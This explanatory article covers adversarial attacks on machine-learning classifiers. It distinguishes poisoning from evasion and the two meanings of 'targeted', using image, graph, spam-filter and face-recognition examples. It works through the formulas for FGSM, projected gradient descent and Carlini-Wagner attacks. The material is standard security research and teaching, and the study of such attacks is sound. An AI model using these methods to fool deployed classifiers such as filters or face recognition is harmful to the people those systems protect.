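# Targeted and non-targeted adversarial attacks, and the difference between poisoning and evasion

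## What an attack on a classifier changes and what it aims at

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to data, made so that the model gives wrong outputs. In a poisoning attack the attacker changes the data the model learns from. In an evasion attack the attacker leaves the learning alone and changes what the finished model receives as input. Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong output chosen in advance, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. (Some authors use "targeted" for the choice of victim instead.)

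Research on the subject started with spam in 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a simple spam filter while leaving it readable, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field. The first known poisoning attack was made in 2006 against software that learned to recognise computer worms, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects in photographs changed their answers after alterations too small for a person to notice. Most of the examples below are photographs for that reason, but the definitions apply to other data too.

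### Classifiers, logits and loss

A classifier is a function that takes an input and picks one class from a fixed list. It receives a greyscale photograph as one brightness value between 0 and 1 per pixel, and a colour photograph as three such values per pixel. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit.

The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces logits of 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "ambulance". The softmax gives 81%, 18% and about 0.5%. It preserves the ranking of the logits, so an attacker who wants a wrong answer has to make some other logit higher than the one for "cat".

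The function's scores depend on its parameters, which can number in the millions in a modern network. Training sets their values. The trainer collects examples with known labels and chooses a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on an example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. For the photograph above, it is 0.21. If the correct label had been "ambulance", it would be 5.2. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the total loss over the labelled examples, usually with a penalty added to discourage extreme parameter values. During testing and later use, the parameters stay fixed and the model runs on new inputs.

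### Two gradients

The gradient, a list of slopes, guides the adjustment. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if one number increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. These numbers can be the parameters or the pixels. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, point out that backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing slopes in a network, computes them for both.

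A very small example shows the difference. Suppose an image has four grey pixels, x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), and a classifier with two classes has four parameters, w = (1, 2, −1, −2). The classifier multiplies each pixel by its parameter and adds the results. The sum, here 0.5, is the "cat" logit minus the "ambulance" logit. Because it is positive, the classifier predicts "cat", and the loss is 0.47.

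- The gradient with respect to the parameters is (−0.08, −0.30, −0.19, −0.15). Every slope is negative, so a learning step raises all four parameters a little and the loss falls.
- The gradient with respect to the pixels is (−0.38, −0.76, 0.38, 0.76). An attacker wants the loss to rise, and so darkens the first two pixels and brightens the last two.

In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter point out that the method that finds good parameters will also find a bad change to the input. In their example, a network classifies a photograph as "pig" with 91% confidence. After carefully computed noise, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the network classifies it as "airliner" with 99% confidence.

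Poisoning acts through the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters rather than its input. Each training example contributes to that gradient, so an attacker who controls some of the examples can influence the parameters the model learns.

### How large a change counts

If the attacker could change the input without limit, evasion would be trivial, since they could replace the cat with a photograph of an ambulance. Attacks therefore have a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. For images, the budget limits the distance between the original x and the altered x′. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure that distance. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity is the largest difference at any single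 pixel.

Here are two ways to break the four-pixel classifier:

| Image | Pixels | Lead of "cat" | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pixel shifted slightly | 0.1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | −0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel shifted a lot | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The model classifies both altered images as "ambulance", with identical scores. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows only the first image, while an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the second. A model can therefore be safe under one budget and vulnerable under another.

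The first of these changes works because four small effects add up. A real photograph has many more to add. A colour image 224 pixels on each side contains 150,528 numbers, and a tiny shift in each can be enough to change the classification. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody could see. They also concede that none of the three distances perfectly measures what looks similar to a person. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still lists the same three as the common limits.

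There are two ways to use a distance to measure an attack. The first is to look for the smallest change that works. Xu and colleagues define a model's robustness at a given input as the size of that change. For the four-pixel image, it is about 0.083 in L-infinity, and shifting every pixel by the same larger amount, each in the right direction, flips the label. The second is to fix the maximum size of the change and measure the attack success rate over many inputs. For a non-targeted attack, this rate is the share of altered inputs that the model labels wrongly. For a targeted attack, it is the share to which the model gives the chosen wrong label.

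The success rate depends on which inputs are counted. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who accepts the easiest wrong class needs no change on the other 20% of inputs. Counting those inputs as successes overstates how well the attack works. It also helps to know how much the attack changed the inputs. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of attacks on medical-imaging models, reports L2 distance and two image-quality scores alongside the success rate.

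### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute a gradient directly. An attacker who has the parameters and the rest of the model's design has white-box access. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers assume it because it gives the worst case.

With black-box access, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can still estimate the slopes by changing the input slightly and watching how the scores change. If the answers contain only a label, the attacker can still trace the boundary where one label changes to another. According to NIST, recent methods need fewer than 1,000 queries in most cases. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking an image network knows what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels,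 and can guess fairly well what sort of pictures it was trained on. Gray-box access falls between white-box and black-box access, as when the attacker knows the training data but not the parameters.

That guess is enough to build a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect, unlike the closed victim. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate, uses them to alter an image, and submits the image to the victim. If the victim also misclassifies the image, the attack has transferred. In the strict version of this setting in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker sends the victim no queries while preparing the image.

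Transfer happens because separately trained models have partly the same boundaries between classes. How often it happens depends on the victim model and the attack method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran non-targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, or about 0.06, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. A basic attack that follows the input gradient in ten small steps fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of the images. The same altered images fooled VGG-16, a network of the same broad family, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. One of the better methods in the comparison, built to transfer, reached 84.6% and 46.3% on those two victims, while its success rate on the surrogate was about two points lower than the basic attack's. So a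 success rate near 100% usually means that the attacker tested the attack on the same model used to prepare it.

### Graphs

Some models classify items by their connections as well as their content. Their input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, in which each node has a list of numbers called features. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used citation networks, which have been the standard test bed since. In one of them, Cora, the 2,708 nodes are papers, the 5,429 edges are citations, and each paper's 1,433 features record the words in it. Every paper belongs to one of seven classes, and the task, called node classification, is to predict the class of most papers from the known labels of a few. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class. The unlabelled papers were also in the graph during training, which is called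 transductive learning.

A graph neural network does this by mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. In Kipf and Welling's version, the graph convolutional network, one layer works like this:

1. Link every node to itself, so that its own features stay in the mix.
2. For each node, add up its own features and its neighbours', giving the contribution of node j to node i the weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of links, the one to itself included.
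3. Multiply the result by a matrix of trained parameters and set negative values to zero.

The last layer produces one logit per class for every node instead of applying step 3's cut-off. With two layers, a paper's prediction depends on papers up to two citations away. In general, k rounds of mixing bring in every node within k steps, as Bahi explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026).

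This gives an attacker an option that doesn't exist with photographs. Suppose paper A has citation links to papers B and C, which have no other links. In the first layer, A's own words get a weight of 1/3, and those of B and C get about 0.41 each. The attacker then adds a false citation between A and D, a biology paper with no links. The weight of A's own words drops to 1/4, and the words of B, C and D get about 0.35 each. The biology paper now counts as much as either of A's real neighbours, even though A's text hasn't changed.

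The budget for an attack on a graph is a count of changes, because the distances used for pictures make little sense for graphs. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) add the number of changed entries in the table of links to the number of changed features and cap the total. They admit that it is hard to say when such changes would go unnoticed, since people can't inspect a graph by eye as they can a photograph.

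Even a few changes can do real damage. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) allowed one change per attack on Cora and did not alter the trained graph convolutional network. They targeted papers that the network had classified correctly. Six published attacks, each prepared on a surrogate model, made the network misclassify between 26% and 32% of these papers. A crude method that chose edges without using gradients made it misclassify 13%.

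### One photograph, two questions

An attacker who wants a model to misclassify the photograph of the cat may accept any wrong answer (a non-targeted attack) or want a particular one, such as "ambulance" (a targeted attack). These aims can take very different amounts of work. In the logits given earlier, "dog" trails "cat" by 1.5, while "ambulance" trails it by 5. Attacks also differ in what the attacker alters. Evasion changes only the photograph, so the model still classifies a clean copy as "cat". Poisoning changes the training data, so the model may misclassify even the clean copy.

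## Two meanings of "targeted": which wrong answer, and which victim

An attacker who alters one photograph of a cat and accepts any wrong label is making a non-targeted attack by the definition used so far. Many security researchers would call the same attack targeted, because they use the word for the choice of victim and the attacker has picked one photograph. This usage is older and comes from work on spam filters and intrusion detectors.

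### Filters with two classes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sort attacks along three axes, extending a scheme they had published in 2006 in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*

- Influence is what the attacker can touch. Causative attacks are poisoning attacks, while exploratory attacks leave the training alone.
- Security violation is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the filter (false negatives). An availability attack denies service, usually by making the filter block harmless items (false positives).
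- Specificity is the range of items the attacker cares about. A targeted attack is aimed at one particular item, and an indiscriminate attack at a broad class of them.

The axes are independent, so they give at least eight kinds of attack. Barreno and colleagues add that each axis is a spectrum, especially specificity.

In one of their examples, a spammer wants to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" past a filter that looks only at which words a message contains. The spammer first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter trains on these and learns to treat their words as harmless, the advertisement later gets through. This is a causative integrity attack. It is targeted if the spammer has one particular message to deliver, and indiscriminate if the spammer has many variants and needs only one to get through.

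Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe two availability attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing a huge vocabulary, 90,000 words in one version. After retraining, the filter treats all those words as more suspicious and blocks legitimate mail of every sort. In the focused attack, the attacker tries to block one expected email by guessing some of its words and sending spam that contains them. Huang and colleagues tested this on 200 emails, giving the attacker a 50% chance of guessing each word. Both attacks were highly effective even when the attacker's messages made up a small percentage of the training set. Both also cause the same error, legitimate mail marked as spam. Huang and colleagues call the dictionary attack indiscriminate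 and the focused attack targeted only because of which mail is blocked.

None of the three axes specifies which wrong label the attacker wants. With two classes, the attacker has no choice of wrong label, since a spam message can only be mistaken for a legitimate one. The security-violation axis comes closest, because it distinguishes the two directions of error. But once the attacker has chosen the victims, their correct labels determine the direction.

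Barreno and colleagues' formal model includes a cost for every combination of item, correct label and label given, so with more than two labels it could represent a preference for one mistake over another. They nevertheless limited their analysis to two classes, writing that extending it was not straightforward and that most security systems make one basic distinction anyway.

### Classifiers with many classes

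An image classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 wrong labels for any photograph. Carlini and Wagner call an attack targeted or untargeted according to which of these wrong labels the attacker will accept. The definition doesn't depend on the victim, because the attacker starts from a given photograph.

The same distinction applies to security classifiers that sort malicious programs into families. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) distinguishes attacks that move a file from family A to any other family from attacks that move it specifically to family B. A detector that only separates malicious programs from benign ones offers no such choice, because each program has only one possible wrong label. Its defenders may care about only one kind of error, a malicious program that passes as benign, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out.

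Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), list four goals:

1. Confidence reduction makes the model less sure of its answer.
2. Misclassification changes the answer to any other class.
3. Targeted misclassification produces an input that the model assigns to a chosen class. The attacker need not start from a real photograph.
4. Source/target misclassification makes the model assign one specific input to a chosen class.

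Goals 3 and 4 both involve a chosen label. They differ in whether it matters which input receives it, so the list still includes the choice of victim under another name. Later papers differ on whether these are separate goals. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats "source-target" and "targeted" as two names for one goal. *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) illustrates targeted misclassification with a classifier that labels every adversarial input "cat", and source/target misclassification with one that makes this mistake only for dogs.

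### Two scales in place of one word

Biggio and Roli proposed a separate term for each meaning. Attack specificity describes the victims. It ranges from targeted, where the attacker wants errors on a specific set of samples, such as those of one user, to indiscriminate, where errors on any samples will do. Error specificity describes the wrong answer. In an error-specific attack, the attacker wants the model to output one particular class, while in an error-generic attack, any class but the true one will do.

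Biggio, Roli and others needed the second scale when they extended an earlier two-class attack to classifiers with more classes. In their three-colour example, a blue point lies nearest to the red region, so an error-generic attack pushes it into red. An error-specific attack whose target is green has to push it towards the green region instead.

In a footnote, Biggio and Roli decline to follow Papernot and colleagues, who had used "targeted" for attacks that aim to cause a specific error. They object because security researchers had for years used the word for attacks aimed at specific victims, and a second meaning would cause confusion. The objection is fair, but it came too late to change how researchers who attack image classifiers use the word.

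Let V be the set of inputs on which the attacker wants errors. For each input x in V, let T(x) be the set of wrong labels the attacker accepts. An evasion or poisoning attack succeeds on x if the model's final label for x is in T(x). Attack specificity depends on how wide V is, and error specificity depends on how many labels T(x) contains.

From here on, "targeted" and "non-targeted" refer only to T(x). In a targeted attack, T(x) contains one label, and in a non-targeted attack, it contains every label except the correct one. An attack is victim-specific if V is narrow and indiscriminate if V is wide. This usage follows the image literature, but many papers on graphs and on poisoning use "targeted" to mean victim-specific, so their terms need translating.

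### Graph surveys and the NIST taxonomy

Researchers who attack graph models had good reason to keep the older usage. In a citation network, the papers are nodes of one graph, and a single false citation can change the predictions for several of them, so an attacker has to decide which papers matter. In *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) call an attack targeted if it is aimed at a subset of the nodes, usually one, and non-targeted if it is aimed at all of them. They note that the words mean something else in computer vision. For graphs, they recommend using "targeted" only for the range of nodes attacked and stating separately whether the attacker wants a specific error.

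Jin and colleagues use both meanings. For node classification, they call an attack targeted if it aims at a small set of test nodes. For models that classify whole graphs, such as one graph per molecule, they call an attack targeted if it forces a specific label. The switch makes some sense because each graph is a separate item, like a photograph. But it makes their overview of published attacks hard to read, because one column covers both meanings. The overview lists Metattack as untargeted because it lowers a model's accuracy over all test nodes. It also lists ReWatt, an attack on whole-graph classification, as untargeted, which by the survey's definition means that any wrong label will do. Nettack is listed as targeted because it attacks chosen nodes, and the column doesn't show which wrong class it aims for.

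*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy cited earlier, is meant to create a standard terminology, but it also uses "targeted" in both ways. It calls an evasion attack targeted if the attacker chooses the class the model will output. It defines a targeted poisoning attack as one that changes the model's prediction on a small number of chosen samples, but the definition doesn't specify the new label.

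The taxonomy groups attackers' goals under three headings:

- An availability breakdown disrupts other people's access to the system's services.
- An integrity violation makes the system perform against its purpose and give predictions that suit the attacker.
- A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model.

Vassilev and colleagues separate availability from integrity differently than Barreno and colleagues do, although two of the headings sound like Barreno and colleagues' second axis. They describe availability poisoning as a general loss of performance on all samples, and they class poisoning aimed at a few samples as an integrity violation. The number of victims therefore helps decide the type of violation, whereas Barreno and colleagues treated the two separately. Huang and colleagues class the focused attack on SpamBayes as an availability attack because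 it blocks legitimate mail. But it harms only one email, so by the NIST definitions it would be targeted poisoning and therefore an integrity violation.

### The four combinations

Any choice of victims can go with any choice of wrong answer:

| | Non-targeted (any wrong label) | Targeted (one chosen label) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim-specific | Image: the model gives the cat photograph any label but "cat". Graph: false citations make the model assign paper A to any wrong subject. | Image: the model labels the cat photograph "ambulance". Graph: false citations make the model assign paper A to one chosen subject. |
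| Indiscriminate | Image: a single noise pattern makes the model mislabel most photographs. Graph: altered citations lower accuracy over all test papers. | Image: a single noise pattern makes the model label every photograph "ambulance". Graph: altered citations make the model assign all test papers to one chosen subject. |

Under both definitions, an attack that gets one cat photograph labelled "ambulance" is targeted, and one that causes a general loss of accuracy is not. This agreement may explain why the double meaning so often goes unmentioned. The definitions differ on the other two cases. When the attacker accepts any wrong label for one photograph, the attack is targeted by Barreno and colleagues' definition and untargeted by Carlini and Wagner's. When the attacker wants every photograph labelled "ambulance", the reverse is true.

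### Hard cases

With a two-class filter, T(x) can contain only one label, so every attack is both targeted and non-targeted. SpamBayes, however, compares each message's score with two thresholds and has a third label, "unsure", for scores in between. Users still see "unsure" messages but never see those marked as spam. An attacker who wants to hide a legitimate email therefore needs the label "spam", while one who wants to cause trouble may accept either label. Huang and colleagues plotted the share of legitimate mail marked as spam and the share marked as spam or unsure, in effect measuring a targeted and a non-targeted success rate for the same attack. The thresholds also mean that confidence reduction can change the label, whereas it leaves an ordinary classifier's answer unchanged.

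In face recognition, dodging means trying not to be recognised, and impersonation means trying to pass as somebody else. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face-recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames that could serve either purpose. According to Motherboard, one of the researchers, a white man, passed for the actress Milla Jovovich, and the glasses fooled the commercial program Face++ 90% of the time. A 2018 paper by the same group equates impersonation with targeted attacks and dodging with untargeted ones.

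Both aims are victim-specific, since the wearer wants errors only on their own face, so Barreno and colleagues would call both targeted. Impersonation can cause further confusion because, in everyday speech, the "target" is the colleague whom the wearer impersonates. In the notation above, the colleague's name is the only label in T(x). The system may still recognise the colleague's own photographs correctly.

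Whether dodging is non-targeted depends on which answers the system can give. If it must always return a name from its list, the dodger can accept any name but their own, so the attack is non-targeted. If it can also answer "unknown", and the dodger needs that answer because some of the other names would also raise an alarm, the attack is targeted because only one label is acceptable.

Now suppose an attacker wants the model to label the cat photograph "ambulance", "bus" or "fire engine", and doesn't mind which. T(x) then contains three labels, so the attack is neither targeted nor non-targeted if the model has other wrong labels, such as "dog". A classifier with m classes allows 2^(m−1) − 1 choices of T(x) for each input. With three classes there are three choices, two of them targeted and one non-targeted. With ten there are 511, of which nine are targeted, one is non-targeted and 501 lie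 in between.

Carlini and Wagner describe a non-targeted attack as a more efficient and often less accurate way to run a targeted attack for every wrong label and keep the closest result. An attacker who wants any vehicle label can do the same with only the three vehicle labels. Suppose the smallest L2 changes that work are 0.6 for "dog", 1.7 for "bus", 1.9 for "ambulance" and 2.2 for "fire engine", and that every other wrong label needs more. The non-targeted attack then needs a change of 0.6, the vehicle attack 1.7, and an attack that accepts only "ambulance" 1.9. Accepting more labels never increases the smallest change needed.

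Whether an attack counts as targeted also depends on how specific the model's classes are. If the model had a single class for vehicles, an attacker with the same goal would be making a targeted attack.

The last case is a single noise pattern that makes the model assign every image to one class. Vassilev and colleagues describe a weaker version, a universal perturbation that causes errors on most images but doesn't fix which errors. If the pattern always produces "ambulance", the attack is targeted in its wrong answer but indiscriminate in its victims. It can't cause an error on a photograph of an ambulance. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a perfect attack of this kind therefore leaves the model with 10% accuracy, while a perfect non-targeted attack would leave it with 0%. A fair success rate excludes photographs that already belong to the chosen class.

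An indiscriminate aim does not require a shared pattern. An attacker could compute a separate change for each photograph so that the model labels every one an ambulance, with the same V and the same T(x). A shared pattern saves work because the attacker can prepare it once and apply it to photographs not yet taken. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face-recognition systems, separates goals (dodging and impersonation) from capabilities (individual and universal attacks).

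## How each goal is pursued against a trained image classifier

Suppose a trained classifier correctly labels a photograph x as y, and an attacker may add any change δ of size at most ε. A non-targeted attacker wants the classifier to output any label other than y, while a targeted attacker wants it to output a specific wrong label, t.

Gradients are no help with either goal as it stands. A slightly different photograph nearly always gets the same label, so the slope of the label is zero almost everywhere. Attackers therefore work on a quantity that changes smoothly with the pixels, usually the cross-entropy loss L:

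- Non-targeted: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Targeted: minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, measured in whichever distance sets the budget. An attacker who switches between the two goals has to change both the label and the direction of the search. Minimising the loss on y would only increase the model's confidence that the image shows a cat, which is the correct label.

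The loss is an imperfect measure of whether an attack has succeeded. Suppose the model gives one altered photograph of a cat 40% for "cat", 30% for "dog" and 30% for "fox", and gives another 48% for "cat" and 52% for "dog". It labels only the first correctly, yet the loss on "cat" is higher for the first (0.92) than for the second (0.73).

The 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues was targeted but had no fixed budget. They looked for the smallest L2 change that produced a chosen label.

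### A classifier with three classes

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how the goals come apart. Let x1 and x2 be the changes to two pixels, so that (0, 0) is the unaltered image and negative values darken a pixel. The classifier computes three logits:

- A = 3
- B = 1 + 3x1 + 4x2
- C = 1 − 2x2

At (0, 0) the model correctly outputs A, assigning it a probability of about 79%. B and C split the rest equally, so by score alone they look equally easy to reach.

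Because logit A never changes, an attacker only has to raise one of the other logits by 2. A logit rises fastest in the direction of its gradient, and the gradient's length is the rise per unit of L2 distance.

| Wrong class | Gap behind A | Gradient | Length of gradient | Smallest L2 change | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | (3, 4) | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| C | 2 | (0, −2) | 2 | 2/2 = 1.0 | (0, −1) |

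At exactly these distances the wrong class ties with A, and moving slightly further gives the wrong label. An attacker therefore has to move the input just over 0.4 to force any error and just over 1.0 to force C.

A non-targeted attacker who follows the cross-entropy loss doesn't go straight towards B. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the loss on the correct label. It is the sum of the wrong classes' gradients, each weighted by that class's probability, minus the correct class's gradient weighted by one minus its probability. In this example A's gradient is zero and B and C both have a probability of about 0.107, so the sum is

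0.107 × (3, 4) + 0.107 × (0, −2) = (0.32, 0.21).

That has the same direction as (3, 2), because raising B pushes x2 up, raising C pushes it down, and the two effects partly cancel. Along this direction B rises by 17/√13, or about 4.71, per unit of distance, compared with 5 along (3, 4). A single step therefore has to be 2√13/17, or about 0.424, long to cause an error, which is 6% longer than necessary. A targeted attacker who lowers the loss on B instead needs a step only slightly longer than 0.4, because that gradient points almost exactly along (3, 4).

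### One step

The simplest attack of this kind takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, and their version is non-targeted. The targeted version appears in Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*:

- Non-targeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))
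- Targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero slope changes by the full ε. This is the best single step under an L-infinity budget, because the limit on one pixel doesn't depend on how much the others change. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs and slopes of average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn.

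The method is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. With ε = 0.1, it produces the evenly shifted version of the four-pixel image described earlier. With two classes, the targeted and non-targeted formulas give the same image, because raising the loss on "cat" lowers the loss on "ambulance".

With three classes, the non-targeted and targeted steps can differ. In the example above with ε = 0.3, the non-targeted step goes to (0.3, 0.3), where B's score is 3.1 and the model outputs B. The targeted step for C goes to (−0.3, −0.3), where C's score has risen only to 1.6 and the model still outputs A. The attacker would need an ε of 1 to reach C.

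For targeted attacks meant only to test a model, Kurakin and colleagues set t to either a random class or the class the model considers least likely. The least likely class is useful on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog. A non-targeted attack there may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, as *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) notes, whereas targeting the least likely class makes for a serious mistake, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

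Kurakin and colleagues accidentally discovered a side effect of using the correct label in the formula. A network they trained on images made with the non-targeted one-step method classified such images more accurately than clean ones. The correct label had been used to compute the change to each image, and the network had learned to infer the label from that change. The effect disappeared when they attacked with a formula that didn't use the correct label, or took many steps instead of one.

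### Many steps

A gradient is only accurate close to the image at which the attacker computed it. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual way to attack a model whose parameters are known. For an L-infinity budget it works like this:

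1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on y (non-targeted) or on t (targeted) at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α, in the direction that raises the loss on y or lowers the loss on t.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to the valid range.
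5. Repeat from step 2. If the model still gives an unwanted answer at the end, restart from another random point.

The non-targeted step is x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))), where P is the projection. The targeted step replaces the plus with a minus and y with t. The word "descent" is misleading for the non-targeted version, which increases the loss. Under an L2 budget, attackers usually use the gradient itself rather than its sign.

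Recomputing the gradient helps in the three-class example. After one small step along (3, 2), B has become more probable than C, so B's gradient gets more weight and the next step turns towards (3, 4).

Mądry and colleagues tested whether such a search gets stuck. For a few images, they started it from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final losses were very similar, although the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better solutions. If so, a model that withstood this search would withstand all such attacks.

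### Margins and the confidence constant

Cross-entropy mixes all the classes. A margin compares just two scores at a time, and its sign shows whether the attack has worked. Biggio and Roli use this objective for the non-targeted attacker, where fₗ(x′) is the model's score for class l:

maximise [max over l ≠ y of fₗ(x′)] − f_y(x′)

The max is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class for the current image, and that class can change as the image changes. The expression is negative when the model classifies the image correctly and positive when it misclassifies it.

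For the targeted attacker they reverse the sign and put the target in place of the correct class:

maximise f_t(x′) − [max over l ≠ t of fₗ(x′)]

For a targeted attack, the max is taken over every class except the target, because the target's logit must exceed all the others, not just that of the correct class. At the point (3, −1.1) in the three-class example, C's logit is 3.2, which is higher than that of A, the correct class. But B's logit is 5.6, so an attack targeting C fails.

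Both objectives reward the attacker for continuing to alter the image after the predicted label has changed, up to the allowed limit ε. Biggio and Roli defend this choice because they consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should change the image as little as possible. An attacker who can change a photograph by ε has no reason to stop at the boundary between two classes. In their view, the smallest change that alters the label is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but a security test should let the attacker make the model misclassify with high confidence.

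Carlini and Wagner look for small changes but let the attacker set how confident the wrong answer must be. Their L2 attack is targeted and solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( [max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′)] − Z_t(x′), −κ ),

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner max finds the target's strongest rival, so the difference is the target's deficit. The outer max stops f from falling below −κ. With κ = 0, the attacker gains nothing by going beyond a tie. With κ = 1, the search continues until the target leads by a full logit. In the three-class example, raising κ from 0 to 1 lengthens the change from 0.4 to 0.6 for B and from 1.0 to 1.5 for C. The extra distance buys a wrong answer that is more likely to transfer to another model.

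The constant c sets how much failing to reach the target counts relative to distance. If c is too small, the optimal solution stops short of the target. In the example with κ = 0, c has to be at least 0.16 to reach B and at least 1 to reach C. There is no such formula for real networks, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works, with 20 rounds of bisection and 10,000 gradient steps in each. They keep every pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimizing w.

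This f, the logit margin, was chosen from seven candidates. On images of handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, attacks using the logit margin and the cross-entropy loss both succeeded every time, but the average L2 change was smaller with the margin (3.47 versus 4.35). A non-targeted version changes only the difference inside f, which becomes the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong-class logit.

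### The nearest error is the easiest target

In the three-class example the cost of any error, 0.4, was the smaller of the two targeted costs. That holds for every classifier and every distance. Let d(t) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model output the wrong class t, and let d* be the size of the smallest change that makes it output any wrong class. Then

d* = the minimum of d(t) over all wrong classes t.

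The proof takes two steps.

1. A change that makes the model output some wrong class t is also a successful non-targeted attack. So d* is no larger than d(t), whichever t it is, and hence no larger than the smallest of them.
2. Take the smallest change that causes any error. The model must output some particular wrong class, say s, for the altered image. The same change is therefore a successful targeted attack on s, so d(s) is no larger than d*, and neither is the smallest of the d(t).

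Each side is no larger than the other, so they are equal. (Where the nearest point is a tie between classes, as in the example, no single smallest change exists. The argument then works with changes as close to the limit as one likes, because the number of classes is finite.)

A model that resists every non-targeted attack within a given perturbation budget also resists every targeted attack within that budget, because a targeted attack succeeds only if it causes a particular error.

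Resistance to targeted attacks toward one class doesn't imply resistance to non-targeted attacks. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can't make the three-class model output C, but can make it output B with a change of 0.4. Similarly, proving that no attacker can get a cat classified as an ambulance doesn't show that no attacker can get it classified as a dog. Resistance to non-targeted attacks is equivalent to resistance to targeted attacks toward every wrong class.

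### Why evaluators test class by class

The above applies to the best possible attacks. In practice, a search for any error can miss errors that a search for a particular class would find, so it can be useful to try each wrong class in turn, even though this takes longer. If searches were perfect, a single non-targeted attack would give the same result on every photograph, and the longer procedure would be unnecessary.

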